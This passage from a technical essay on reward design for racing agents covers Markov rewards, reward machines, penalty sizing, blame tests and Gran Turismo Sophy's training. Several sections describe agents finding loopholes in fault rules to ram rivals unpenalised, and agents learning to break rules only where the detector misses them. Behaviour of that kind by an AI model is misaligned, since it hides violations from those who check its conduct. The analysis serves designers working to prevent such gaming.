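The cars in two races can reach exactly the same positions and speeds after different moves. In the first race, the defender may have already blocked on the left and returned to the racing line, while in the second it has driven straight. If it now moves right to block, the move is illegal in the first race and legal in the second. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so if the state contains just positions and speeds, the reward must be the same for both moves.

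Suppose a block is worth 10 points, an illegal one also incurs a 20-point penalty, and the defender has already used its one legal block in half of the races that reach this position (invented numbers). An agent that can't tell whether it has already blocked averages 0 points if it always blocks and 0 if it never does. An agent that can tell will block only when it is legal, and averages 5. Even if the software counts blocks and applies the penalty accurately, the agent can't learn to block only once unless it remembers its blocks or is shown the count.

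The fix is to add the number of blocking moves so far on this straight to the state. If s is the old state and n is this number, the new state is (s, n), and the penalty applies when n goes from 1 to 2. Thakkar and colleagues do this in their discrete game, where each player's state includes the number of recent lane changes.

A reward machine generalises the counter. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state, with rules for moving between them and paying rewards. A separate labelling function watches the environment and reports events, such as "the defender is off the racing line". This machine enforces a slightly simplified one-motion rule:

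| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Defender is on the racing line | Ready | 0 |
| Ready | Defender is off the line | Moved | 0 |
| Moved | Defender is back on the line | Returned | 0 |
| Returned | Defender is off the line again | Moved | −20 |

The machine returns to Start whenever the straight ends or the attacker drops too far behind. A second offence returns it to Moved, so a third block brings another 20-point penalty.

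In one example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Entering the office earns 1 point if the robot has already collected the coffee and nothing otherwise. They show that if the agent sees the machine's state along with the environment's, the reward becomes Markov and standard training methods apply. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) applies the same construction to agents that see only part of their environment, and defines the events from what those agents observe.

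A machine with finitely many states can't count without limit. The one-motion rule needs only four states, but a norm such as "give way to others as often as they have given way to you" could require a tally that keeps growing over an endless series of races. Ordinary reward machines also give fixed rewards. F1 stewards have given both five-second and ten-second penalties for the same listed offence, and a machine fitted to their decisions would need to allow for that variation. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines to rewards that vary at random.

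Sharing fairly over time requires memory for the same reason. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries over four months. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in each of the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 every month. Both plans give the countries equal totals, but under the first, A is ahead at the end of every month except the last. The designer must therefore choose when to assess fairness, and the agent must remember who has received what.

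A finite memory is provably enough exactly when two conditions hold. The measure of how well each party is doing must take only finitely many values, and a regular expression (a simple pattern of the kind used in text searches) must be able to pick out the histories that lead to each value. A running total with no upper limit fails the first condition. A total over a race of known length meets it, because the total can't exceed the number of steps.

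Alamdari and colleagues tested this with a simulated doughnut shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Five customers come and go, and a server chooses who gets each doughnut. The reward at each step is the sum of log(doughnuts received + 1) over the customers, which is larger when the shares are more equal. If the server wastes a doughnut on someone who isn't there, the reward for that step is 0. After each real step, their method, FairQCM, also generates imagined steps in which the customers had previously received different numbers of doughnuts. FairQCM scored higher than the other learning agents. An agent with a recurrent network, which builds its own memory, beat some of the agents that received explicit counts, so a recurrent network is a reasonable choice when the designer doesn't know what to store.

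The same trick would let a racing agent learn from second blocks it never made. The training software could take a recorded block and recompute the penalty as if the defender had already blocked once. The trick works in the doughnut shop because customers' arrivals don't depend on who has eaten what. But a rival driver who has seen one block may expect no second one and attack differently, so the recorded events after the block could differ from what would follow a real second block.

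*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gives older events less weight, so the size of the memory doesn't grow with the length of the task. This suits sharing norms, where an old favour may matter less than a recent one, but not the one-motion rule, under which a block at the start of a straight counts fully until the straight ends.

To diagnose a memory problem, the designer looks for two recordings in which the agent observes the same things at the current step but which get different verdicts. One such pair proves that the agent's state omits something that affects the verdict.

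### Expressiveness

Sometimes no Markov reward will produce the acceptable behaviour, even when the designer knows exactly what that behaviour is. Suppose a sharing norm requires a defender to yield on exactly one of two successive straights, whichever it prefers. Let b₁ and y₁ be the rewards for blocking and yielding on the first straight, and b₂ and y₂ those on the second. The acceptable totals are y₁ + b₂ and b₁ + y₂, and the unacceptable ones are b₁ + b₂ and y₁ + y₂. The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so whatever values the designer picks, the acceptable totals can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones.

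This is a racing version of an example by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but must keep to it.

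A larger state fixes both cases. If the state records whether the defender yielded on the first straight, the designer can reward the defender for doing the opposite on the second. On the grid, the state needs to include the previous direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits Abel and colleagues prove apply to rewards that are Markov in the original environment's state space.

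In a third example, from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, and extra memory doesn't help because the histories are identical. This is harmless until the environment changes and the agent reaches that state. For instance, an agent that has never met a slow car on the racing line may have learned nothing useful about how to respond to one.

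Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists in a small environment. The program calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state and takes each action, and does the same for the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same total and the altered ones less. If the search fails, no such reward exists. A full racing simulator is far too large for this check, but a designer can run it on a toy version of the rule, such as two straights with two choices on each. When Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, some sets were inexpressible under nearly every condition they tried. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward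 that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove limits on what Markov rewards can express in three broad classes of task. The first class involves several objectives, such as speed and rule-keeping. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by those objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. It can't express "fewest violations first, then fastest", except in trivial cases. It also can't express "as fast as possible with violations below a limit".

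Their second class involves attitudes to risk. An agent might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth more on average. They show that, for the usual discount factors, if two Markov rewards rank every possible history in the same order, the totals of one are a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. This rules out the curved scales that economists use to describe caution. A rule that forgives one violation per race but disqualifies a driver for two is similar, because the penalty for each violation depends on how many came before it.

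Adding memory to the state fixes the disqualification rule but not the ranking by violations and then speed. The state can include the number of violations so far in a race, so the penalty can apply when the count reaches two. The ranking, however, compares policies by their average violations across many races, and no record of a single race contains that average. The theorem about weighted sums also still applies to the larger state. A designer can therefore ask whether one complete recording would be enough, in principle, to judge compliance. If not, more memory won't help, and the designer needs a training method that tracks violations separately from the reward.

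These results concern whole rankings of policies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem nearly disappears if only the best policy matters, because a Markov reward can make any fixed, deterministic policy optimal. But they argue that training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a fair point for racing. Suppose one agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 races, and another breaks it twice but wins more often. A designer who puts rule-keeping above winning prefers the first agent, but a weighted sum of the two may favour the second.

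The third class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever going back. A racing example is "always leave the attacker a way past". They prove that an ordinary reward can match such a task in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Recording more of the past doesn't solve this problem, but adding a calculation of which routes are open would, if the designer has a good enough model of the cars and the track. The FIA's car's-width rule uses a distance that anyone can measure instead of that calculation.

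### Blame

Measuring the gap between two cars doesn't show which driver closed it. The verdict depends on both drivers' actions, and the defender controls only its own. In the policy-gradient identity, the rival's action probabilities contribute no term to the gradient because they don't depend on the agent's parameters θ, but they still affect the average. The agent therefore learns to avoid penalties against the rivals it trains with, whether or not it deserved them.

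Training an agent against the test by Huang and colleagues can produce the repeated blocking that the rule was meant to prevent, because the test returns 1 when a weaving attacker crosses behind a defender who drives straight. If attackers weave in half of the training races and the penalty is 20 points, a defender who never moves sideways loses an average of 10 points per race. It can avoid this loss by copying the attacker. When the attacker swerves from −1.0 to +1.0 metres, the defender moves from −0.5 to +0.5 so that the cars always overlap. Block then stays at 1, and the test returns 0.

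One way to diagnose a blame problem is to change one driver's behaviour and run the test again. The designer replaces the defender with a car that holds its line, leaves the attacker's movements as they were, and subtracts the new verdict from the old one:

blame = V(what happened) − V(the same race with the defender holding its line).

With the weaving attacker, the defender was already holding its line, so the verdict stays at 1 and the blame is 0. If the defender instead moves to block an attacker on the left and then on the right, removing those moves would leave the way past open both times, so the verdict falls from 1 to 0 and the blame is 1. The comparison removes false accusations but can't detect violations that the original test missed.

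The difficulty is that the attacker would have driven differently if the defender had held its line. It went right only because the defender had closed the left, and would otherwise have passed on the left without crossing the track. The stewards made this kind of judgement in Abu Dhabi in 2025, when they decided that Norris would have passed Tsunoda on the track. In a simulator, the designer can return to a saved moment and let the attacker's policy respond to a defender that holds its line. The answer then depends on that policy, since a bolder attacker might find a gap that a cautious one wouldn't.

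Even a perfect simulation leaves some cases unsettled. Suppose two cars side by side drift towards each other and touch, and neither drift alone would have caused contact. Changing either driver's behaviour prevents the collision, so the formula gives each of them a blame of 1. It therefore can't show whether one driver was wholly or predominantly to blame, which is the FIA's test. If two defenders both block the same attacker, removing either one leaves the attacker stuck behind the other, so the formula gives neither any blame.

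Designers can avoid some of these calculations by allocating responsibility beforehand, as Thakkar and colleagues do with their larger gap for the following kart. This takes little computation, but it assigns responsibility wrongly when one kart cuts in front of another. According to Thakkar and colleagues, the developers of Gran Turismo Sophy instead had human experts evaluate the trained agent's driving, then adjusted the parameters that controlled its aggressiveness.

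## Penalising violations in the reward

The most direct way to build a rule into a learning agent is to subtract points from its reward whenever the violation test returns 1. The designer has to choose how many. Suppose an illegal block is worth 10 points more to the defender than its best legal move, and the test catches 60% of illegal blocks. With a penalty of P, each illegal block changes the defender's average total by

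10 − 0.6P.

If a violation gains the agent a reward of 10 and the test catches it with probability 0.6, a penalty of P makes the expected gain 10 − 0.6P. This is negative only if P is more than 10/0.6, or about 16.7. In general, the penalty must exceed b/p, where b is what the violation gains and p is the probability that the test catches it.

The calculation assumes that the test is equally likely to catch every illegal block. Real tests miss particular kinds, such as weaving that keeps the attacker covered throughout, and an agent can learn which kinds they are. Suppose the test misses every illegal block in 40% of situations and catches every one in the other 60%. With P at 20, a defender that always blocks illegally averages −2 points per situation, and one that never does averages 0. A defender that blocks illegally only where the test misses it averages 0.4 × 10 = 4, and raising P to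 1,000 doesn't change that average. Training will therefore lead the agent to block illegally only in the undetected 40% of situations, and the designer's count of violations will fall to zero while the blocking continues.

The penalty also has an upper limit, because tests sometimes return 1 for fair driving. If a fair defence is worth 4 points and the test wrongly penalises one in ten, a penalty above 40 makes the agent stop defending altogether. Any P between 16.7 and 40 stops the illegal blocks and keeps the fair defences. If the test wrongly penalises three fair defences in ten, the upper limit drops to 13.3, which is below the lower limit of 16.7. No penalty can then do both, and the designer has to improve the test.

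Delay weakens a penalty too. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of Gran Turismo Sophy, which made ten decisions a second. The training multiplied a reward by 0.9896 for every step of delay, so a reward lost half its weight in 6.6 seconds. At that rate, a penalty arriving 30 seconds after a block would keep about 4% of its weight and would need to be about 384 points to have the same effect as an immediate penalty of 16.7. Stewards often take longer than 30 seconds, so it is better to subtract the points at the moment of the violation.

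Some published rewards can favour a violation. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated road vehicles earn 1.0 for reaching their goal, lose 0.75 for each collision, and keep driving after a crash. Ignoring delay, a car that crashes once and still arrives nets 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for staying put. The reward therefore favours a clean route if the car can find one, but favours crashing over staying put if the only way through involves one collision.

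*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward weights for an agent that races from a camera view. The agent earns 3 points for each unit of distance it gains on a nearby rival. It loses 6 points for touching another car, plus half the square of the difference in speed. If the distances are in metres, as they are for Sophy, the fixed part of the penalty cancels the reward for gaining two metres on one rival. A gentle nudge that lasts a tenth of a second and gains five metres would then earn the agent more points than it loses.

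At the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks Lee and colleagues used in their tests, this agent spent more time touching other cars than a human champion did. They attribute the difference to chance in the first corner, where most collisions happened, so the weights may not be the reason. A version of Sophy that received rivals' exact positions touched them less.

### Sophy's reward

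Sony AI trained its agent Sophy to race against some of the world's best players in Gran Turismo Sport. In those races, human stewards judged the collisions, and the game made a penalised car slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. There were no stewards during training, and the game reported when two cars touched but not whether anyone deserved a penalty.

The reward was a weighted sum of several terms, with weights that the team tuned by hand for each track. The main term was the distance covered along the track. That alone didn't teach the agent to race, because it could follow a fast rival and collect points without risking a crash. The team therefore added a passing term,

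R_pass = Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′),

where dᵢ is the distance along the track from the agent to rival i before a step and dᵢ′ is the distance after it. The sum covers rivals up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. A complete pass through that range adds 60 metres before weighting, and a rival who goes from 20 metres behind to 40 metres ahead takes 60 away. The loss stops the agent from collecting points by passing the same car repeatedly. It also rewards defending, and so gives an illegal block its value.

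Three penalties dealt with contact:

any collision: R_c = −maxᵢ cᵢ

rear-end: R_r = −Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖²

unsporting collision: R_u = −maxᵢ uᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent is touching rival i, and aᵢ is 1 if that rival is ahead. The agent's velocity is v and the rival's is vᵢ. The value of uᵢ is 1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes rival i on a straight, or collides with it in a curve, unless the rival ran into the agent from behind. Otherwise, cᵢ, aᵢ and uᵢ are each 0. The any-collision penalty uses a maximum, so it is no larger for touching three cars at once than for touching one. Because relative speed is squared, hitting the car in front at a relative speed of 10 metres per second is penalised 25 times as heavily as hitting it at 2. The team used the unsporting-collision penalty only at Sarthe, where simply raising the any-collision penalty had made the agent very timid.

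The table shows the results of applying the three formulas to five invented incidents at Sarthe. The values are for a single step, before weighting, and speeds are in metres per second.

| Incident | Any collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into the car ahead on a straight, going 5 m/s faster | −1 | −25 | −1 |
| Agent sideswipes a car slightly behind it on a straight | −1 | 0 | −1 |
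| Rival runs into the back of the agent | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival slightly behind turns into the agent's side in a curve | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent blocks twice and the rival leaves the track without contact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the agent is penalised for the rival's mistake. The behaviour in the last row is close to what Tsunoda did to Norris in Abu Dhabi, and it brings no penalty. None of the reward's terms counts changes of direction or measures the room left at the edge of the track. The reward could discourage repeated blocking only indirectly, because a late move across a rival risks contact.

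### Over-caution and then loopholes

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team reached this combination. The first version penalised every collision, whoever caused it. In tests against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the agent sometimes braked around other cars for no good reason and gave way when they approached. To see the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove round the track alone.

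This illustrates the upper limit on penalties. Any time the agent spent near another car carried some risk of contact, including contact the other driver caused. With a large enough penalty, that risk outweighed everything the agent could gain by racing.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier, a program to predict who was to blame, but had too few labelled collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, using the examples they had and their conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes, which the agents found and used to hit rivals without a penalty. For instance, a rule that always blamed the car behind would let an agent swerve in front of a rival and brake without being penalised. According to Wurman and colleagues, the stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive as the team tried to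 model blame more accurately.

The problem became urgent a little over a week before the first public match, held in July 2021. In an internal test, the agents rammed rivals out of the way and blocked too aggressively when rivals tried to pass. The Polyphony Digital players warned that stewards would disqualify such agents from the real event. In the remaining week, the team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them. The new reward combined a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for clear faults.

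The small penalty closed the loopholes because the agent could no longer hit someone without being penalised. The larger penalties could punish ramming without heavily penalising every close encounter. They still depended on imperfect rules about fault, but a mistake in those rules now left the agent with the small penalty instead of none.

The any-collision penalty made the first agents timid but not the later ones. Sony AI attributes the change to the agents' improved skill at driving near other cars and to training against better opponents. For example, if racing alongside a rival earns 5 points and contact loses 20, an agent that touches its rival in 30% of such encounters averages −1 and will learn to keep away. If better driving cuts that rate to 5%, the average rises to 4, and the same penalty no longer deters the agent from racing alongside rivals. A designer who sets the penalty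 early in a project may therefore need to revisit it as the agent improves.

Part of the improvement came from changing what the agent could observe. An early version measured distances along virtual rays, which left blind spots and didn't show how fast a rival was moving. A later version divided the area around the car into a grid, but the agent's behaviour could change abruptly when a rival crossed from one cell to the next. The final version listed the nearby cars ahead and behind in order, with their positions, velocities and accelerations.

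### The two matches

Each match consisted of three races between four copies of Sophy and four leading Gran Turismo players, with double points for the last race, at Sarthe. On 2 July 2021 the humans won by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision penalties and one warning, and the humans received one collision penalty.

By then, the agents' main weakness was excessive caution. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) reports that Sophy's solo laps at Sarthe were nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans', yet it couldn't close the gap to the leaders until the last lap. One of the four copies of Sophy set the fastest lap of the night while driving alone, just after spinning off. The team then built a test with a single opponent about 60 metres ahead, and the agent again slowed down, although the other car posed no danger.

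The cause was the training data. The agent had rarely met a car 30 to 75 metres ahead, and it relied on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. On the last lap, another copy of the agent passed Tomoaki Yamanaka and then braked as he came back past. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once it was in front, so it had rarely been overtaken in training. The team removed the misleading input, added training situations with cars at those distances, and trained stronger opponents that still drove cleanly. Lowering the collision penalty might have hidden the hesitation, but it would also have reduced the penalty for ramming.

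The agents won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52 and took the first two places in every race. At Sarthe, where most of the incidents happened, they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both sides also received smaller penalties for leaving the track.

Sophy had become much faster in traffic without getting more contact penalties at the track with the most trouble. These numbers are too small to show that either side drove more cleanly, and they depend on the stewards' judgement. The same four human drivers took part both times, so the matches are weak evidence of how the agent would treat less skilled players.

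### Removing the penalties and changing the opponents

Simulated races give better evidence about what the penalties did. Wurman and colleagues changed parts of the October set-up, trained new agents, and raced them at Sarthe in teams of four against four copies of the October agent. The points for the eight finishing places add up to 39, so a score of 19.5 is a draw. For each agent, they averaged the results of ten seven-lap races and counted "questionable collisions", a rough guide to how many penalties stewards might give.

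In one set of tests, either the any-collision penalty or all the collision penalties were removed from the reward. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting, so the penalties did restrain the agent. The measure counted only collisions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the penalties affected blocking or crowding without contact.

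Other tests kept the penalties but varied the training opponents, with five agents trained from scratch against each set. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and had middling scores. Those drivers are fairly slow and behave too much alike, so the penalties taught the agents to avoid hitting only one kind of driver. Their predictions failed when a rival braked or turned differently.

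Agents that trained against crash-prone opponents failed in the opposite way. Collisions were likely whenever another car was near, whatever the agent did, and the any-collision penalty applied to all of them. The agents could reduce their penalties only by avoiding other cars, so they learned to do that and became less competitive. Sony AI calls this a kind of "learned helplessness".

The October agent's mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best on both measures. So the effect of a penalty depends on who else is on the track during training, even if the penalty's size and formula stay the same.

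Training Sophy only against copies of itself wouldn't have worked either. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has raced only its own copies won't expect this, so it will hit the human's car from behind and be penalised. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess or Go, one player's weak move never earns the other a penalty. They also used simple programs to steer some opponents along chosen paths, such as the left side of a straight, so that Sophy would practise situations its usual rivals seldom created.

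### How people chose the final policy

Even after an agent stopped improving overall, more training kept changing it in small ways. One version might be better at passing in the slipstream but worse in a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. The team saved thousands of versions and narrowed them down in stages.

A program first compared policies on lap time, collisions and time off the track, and kept those that no other policy beat on every measure. These then went through trials that covered lap speed and skills such as starting and slipstreaming. After July, the trials also tested whether a policy slowed down behind a distant car or braked when a rival came past. A committee looked at the rankings, plots and videos and picked a few policies that seemed competitive and well behaved. Those policies raced each other in a tournament, and the committee then chose the ones that seemed most likely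 to beat the humans with the fewest penalties. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the remaining candidates, and the team considered their impressions.

The standing start at Sarthe needed special treatment because eight cars reached the first chicane almost together. A group of Sophys could get through fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when humans were among them. The team tried many variations of the reward and chose a policy whose starts the test drivers found acceptable. That policy drove the first 2,100 metres of the October race, and then a slightly more competitive one took over. Even so, the Sophy that started in front collided with a human in the first chicane, slid off and fell to last place before recovering to win.

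People therefore screened out some bad behaviour that the reward did not penalise. A committee watching videos can reject an agent that crowds rivals without touching them, even though the reward has no term for crowding. This makes it hard to say how much of the October agent's good behaviour came from the penalties. The opponent tests give better evidence of the penalties' effect, because the team used the last policy from each training run instead of choosing one by hand. Another team that copied only the reward formulas could easily end up with a worse-behaved agent.

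Lee and colleagues used a simpler filter for their camera-based agent. From each training run, they selected the version with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in contact than the human champion had in his worst race. This limit keeps versions from being selected because they win by ramming, but it still allows nearly as much contact as in the champion's worst race. At Sarthe, the agent's collision time was still higher than the champion's overall.

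### Signs that a penalty is wrong

The table lists what a designer might see when a penalty is badly set, and a way to check each case.

| Problem | What the agent does | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too high | Brakes when a car draws alongside, gives up places it could have defended, rarely tries to pass | Lower the penalty and see whether passing returns before violations do |
| Penalty too low | Breaks the rule mainly where it gains most, and keeps the places it wins | Compare the average gain from a violation with the penalty times the detection rate |
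| Penalty on the wrong event | Is penalised less and less, while people who watch it still object | Review incidents without a penalty, especially where a rival braked hard or left the track |

None of these signs proves that the penalty is set wrong. Sophy's hesitation in July looked like the result of a high penalty but came largely from gaps in its training. An agent may also break a rule because it can't predict its rivals, in which case raising the penalty will make the agent timid before it makes the agent safe.

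Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, trained aggressive and timid agents in Gran Turismo 7. The default reward gave overtaking and collisions a weight of 0.5 each. A program fitted new weights to people's preferences for each style. The weights for the aggressive style were 2.7 for overtaking and almost 0 for collisions, and those for the timid style were 0 for overtaking and 2.4 for collisions. The agents then drove 552 cars in three-lap races at Sarthe, starting last behind 19 built-in drivers.

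The timid agents had fewer collisions than the default ones but attempted fewer passes and finished in worse positions. The aggressive agents had more collisions and left the track more often. They didn't attempt significantly more passes or finish significantly higher, because heavy contact can spin the agent's own car and leaving the track slows it down. The penalty may therefore be too low even if the agent isn't winning more.

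Muslimani and colleagues changed the collision penalty and the overtaking reward at once, so the difference between the two styles doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A third set of agents helps a little, because they also had almost no collision penalty but had an overtaking weight of 1.4 instead of 2.7. They left the track significantly less often than the aggressive agents. How recklessly an agent drives depends on the reward for overtaking as well as on the penalties, so a designer who raises that reward should check the penalties again.

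Trying many penalty sizes usually means training many agents. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, avoid this by training one agent on a whole range of rewards:

r = r_task + Σᵢ θᵢ rᵢ.

The task reward r_task stays fixed. Each rᵢ, weighted by θᵢ, rewards or penalises one style of driving. The training procedure draws new weights at the start of each run and adds them to the agent's observations. After training, a user can change how the agent drives immediately by changing the weights. In Gran Turismo, the styles include overtaking, defending and saving tyres or fuel.

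For aggressiveness, two settings determine the size of a zone around each rival, and the agent loses points while inside it. The agent therefore gets a warning before contact, which a collision penalty can't give. The zone could also penalise crowding that never leads to contact, but a large one would discourage fair side-by-side racing too.

Capobianco and colleagues measured tyre wear and fuel use in their main Gran Turismo experiments. At the strongest settings, the agent could drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop but lapped two to three seconds slower. A designer could plot the same kind of curve for violations and lost places, and use it to choose a penalty. Every point on that curve would still depend on the violation test, so the agent could look well behaved when it had only switched to violations that the test misses.

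### Sophy since the matches

According to Gran Turismo's project timeline, Sophy raced four leading drivers again in July 2022, in an exhibition at the Gran Turismo World Series. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) covers its later history. In February 2023 players of Gran Turismo 7 could race against it for a limited time on four circuits. In GTPlanet's *What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* (2023), project leader Peter Wurman said the team was investigating odd behaviour that players had reported, to see whether it could improve the training.

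Sophy became a permanent part of the game in November 2023, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. In Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality*, the developers write that the main challenge left after the 2022 paper was making the agent stable enough to race players of every level in any of those cars. That is a harder test of etiquette than a match against champions, because weaker players brake and turn less predictably. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players choose the agent's cars, tune them, and set how fast its tyres wore and how much fuel it used. Version 3.0 arrived in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion.

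The 2026 retrospective gives the numbers of cars and tracks for these releases but not their rates of contact or penalties, so readers cannot use it to compare their conduct with that of the 2021 agent. It also describes a 2024 method, Residual-MPPI, that adds a planner to the trained agent so that a user can make it drive more conservatively without retraining. The method needed as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for an alternative that retrains.

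Sophy's reward has kept its basic design. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which compares machine-written rewards with Sophy's, lists the terms in the version it used as a baseline. They include a constant penalty for any collision with another car and a more complex penalty based on an estimate of who was at fault.

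## Learning the penalty from judges, examples and language models

Sony's team had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier to assign fault, but a designer with more data or newer tools may not need to write the test for fault by hand. A program can learn the penalty from incidents that officials have judged, or infer the rule from how people who obey it drive. A language model can write the whole reward from a sentence of instructions. The designer still has to supply evidence of what the rule means, and an agent will learn from any errors in that evidence.

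### Training on verdicts

A classifier needs recordings of incidents together with the officials' verdicts. Let yᵢ be 1 if officials penalised incident i and 0 if they didn't, and let f(xᵢ) be the classifier's estimate of the probability of a penalty, given the recording xᵢ. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log f(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − f(xᵢ))].

The sum is small when f is close to 1 for the penalised incidents and close to 0 for the rest. During training, the designer subtracts P·f(x) from the agent's reward after each incident. If officials would penalise 60% of incidents like x, a good classifier outputs 0.6 and the agent loses 0.6P, which is what it would lose on average if those officials judged the incidents themselves.

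A preference model learns from comparisons instead. Judges watch two recordings and choose the fairer one, and training gives each recording a score s such that

P(judges prefer i to j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

With the Bradley–Terry model, the judges don't have to agree on how bad a move must be to deserve a penalty, but the designer has to choose the score at which the penalty begins.

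Serious offences are rare, so a classifier has few examples of them to learn from. *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to grade football incidents from video as no offence, or as an offence deserving no card, a yellow card or a red card. Only 27 of the 2,916 training incidents were red-card fouls, so never predicting a red card would cause errors on less than 1% of them. On the test set, the model graded 46% of incidents correctly. Its average accuracy across the four grades was 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

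Formula 1 has even fewer examples. According to The Race's *The data that busts F1 2025 stewarding myths*, the stewards had received 509 incidents and cases that season before the Qatar Grand Prix and penalised 153. They gave 17 five- or ten-second penalties for causing a collision and 30 for all other offences, including blocking.

Officials also choose which incidents enter the records. The football dataset in *VARS* (2023) contains only fouls that the referee on the pitch gave. Another referee reviewed all 3,901 and judged that 368 were not offences. Fouls that the first referee missed don't appear, so a classifier can't learn to catch them. The stewards' records are better in this respect because they include 252 investigations that ended without a penalty.

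### How far officials agree

Held and colleagues also showed 77 incidents to 15 certified referees, who could replay three camera angles in slow motion for as long as they liked. To measure agreement, they used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The referees averaged 0.213 on the severity of the offence, and a group of 15 players averaged 0.223. Seven of the referees worked in the top league of their country. They were unanimous on only 16% of the incidents, and on 28% they gave three different verdicts.

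Disagreement on this scale limits how accurate any classifier can be. The referees matched the dataset's severity labels 60% of the time. The model matched them 51% of the time on the same incidents, although it saw only one second of video and the referees saw five. Much of the remaining error may come from the labels.

Looking up precedents still leaves room for disagreement about which ones are valid. For *SoccerNet-FoulRet* (2026), two annotators judged whether past fouls were valid precedents for other fouls. They agreed on 67% of 502 pairs, but the kappa of only 0.238 implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance.

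The Race points out that the drivers' meeting in Qatar discussed only five disputed cases, less than 1% of the 509. That share measures controversy, but it doesn't show how often another panel would have reached the same verdict, because only one panel normally decides each case. Drivers have complained about inconsistency. Oscar Piastri received a ten-second penalty for a first-corner incident in Brazil, while Liam Lawson went unpunished for sliding into Piastri at the next race. PlanetF1's *FIA data highlights frequency of ‘controversial’ F1 penalties* explains that the panel gives great weight to the steward who is a former driver when it judges driving incidents. A verdict may therefore depend partly on who is on duty.

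A designer can reduce this noise by asking several judges to rule on each incident separately and training on the share who would penalise it. If three out of five would, y is 0.6, and the formula above works unchanged. More judges don't help with incidents that none of them has seen, and an agent can exploit gaps in a classifier just as it can in a hand-written test. The designer therefore needs to keep showing the judges new incidents from the agent's own races and retraining the classifier on their verdicts.

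### Inferring the rule from clean driving

Inverse constraint learning infers a rule from recordings of people who obey it, without needing verdicts. Given the reward those people were pursuing, it looks for moves that would have earned more reward but that they didn't make. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, reason that a rule probably forbids such moves.

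Let J(π, g) be the average total of a quantity g when policy π drives. Let π_E be the experts' policy, r the reward and C a set of candidate constraints, each of which assigns a cost to every action in every state. The objective is to

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in C.

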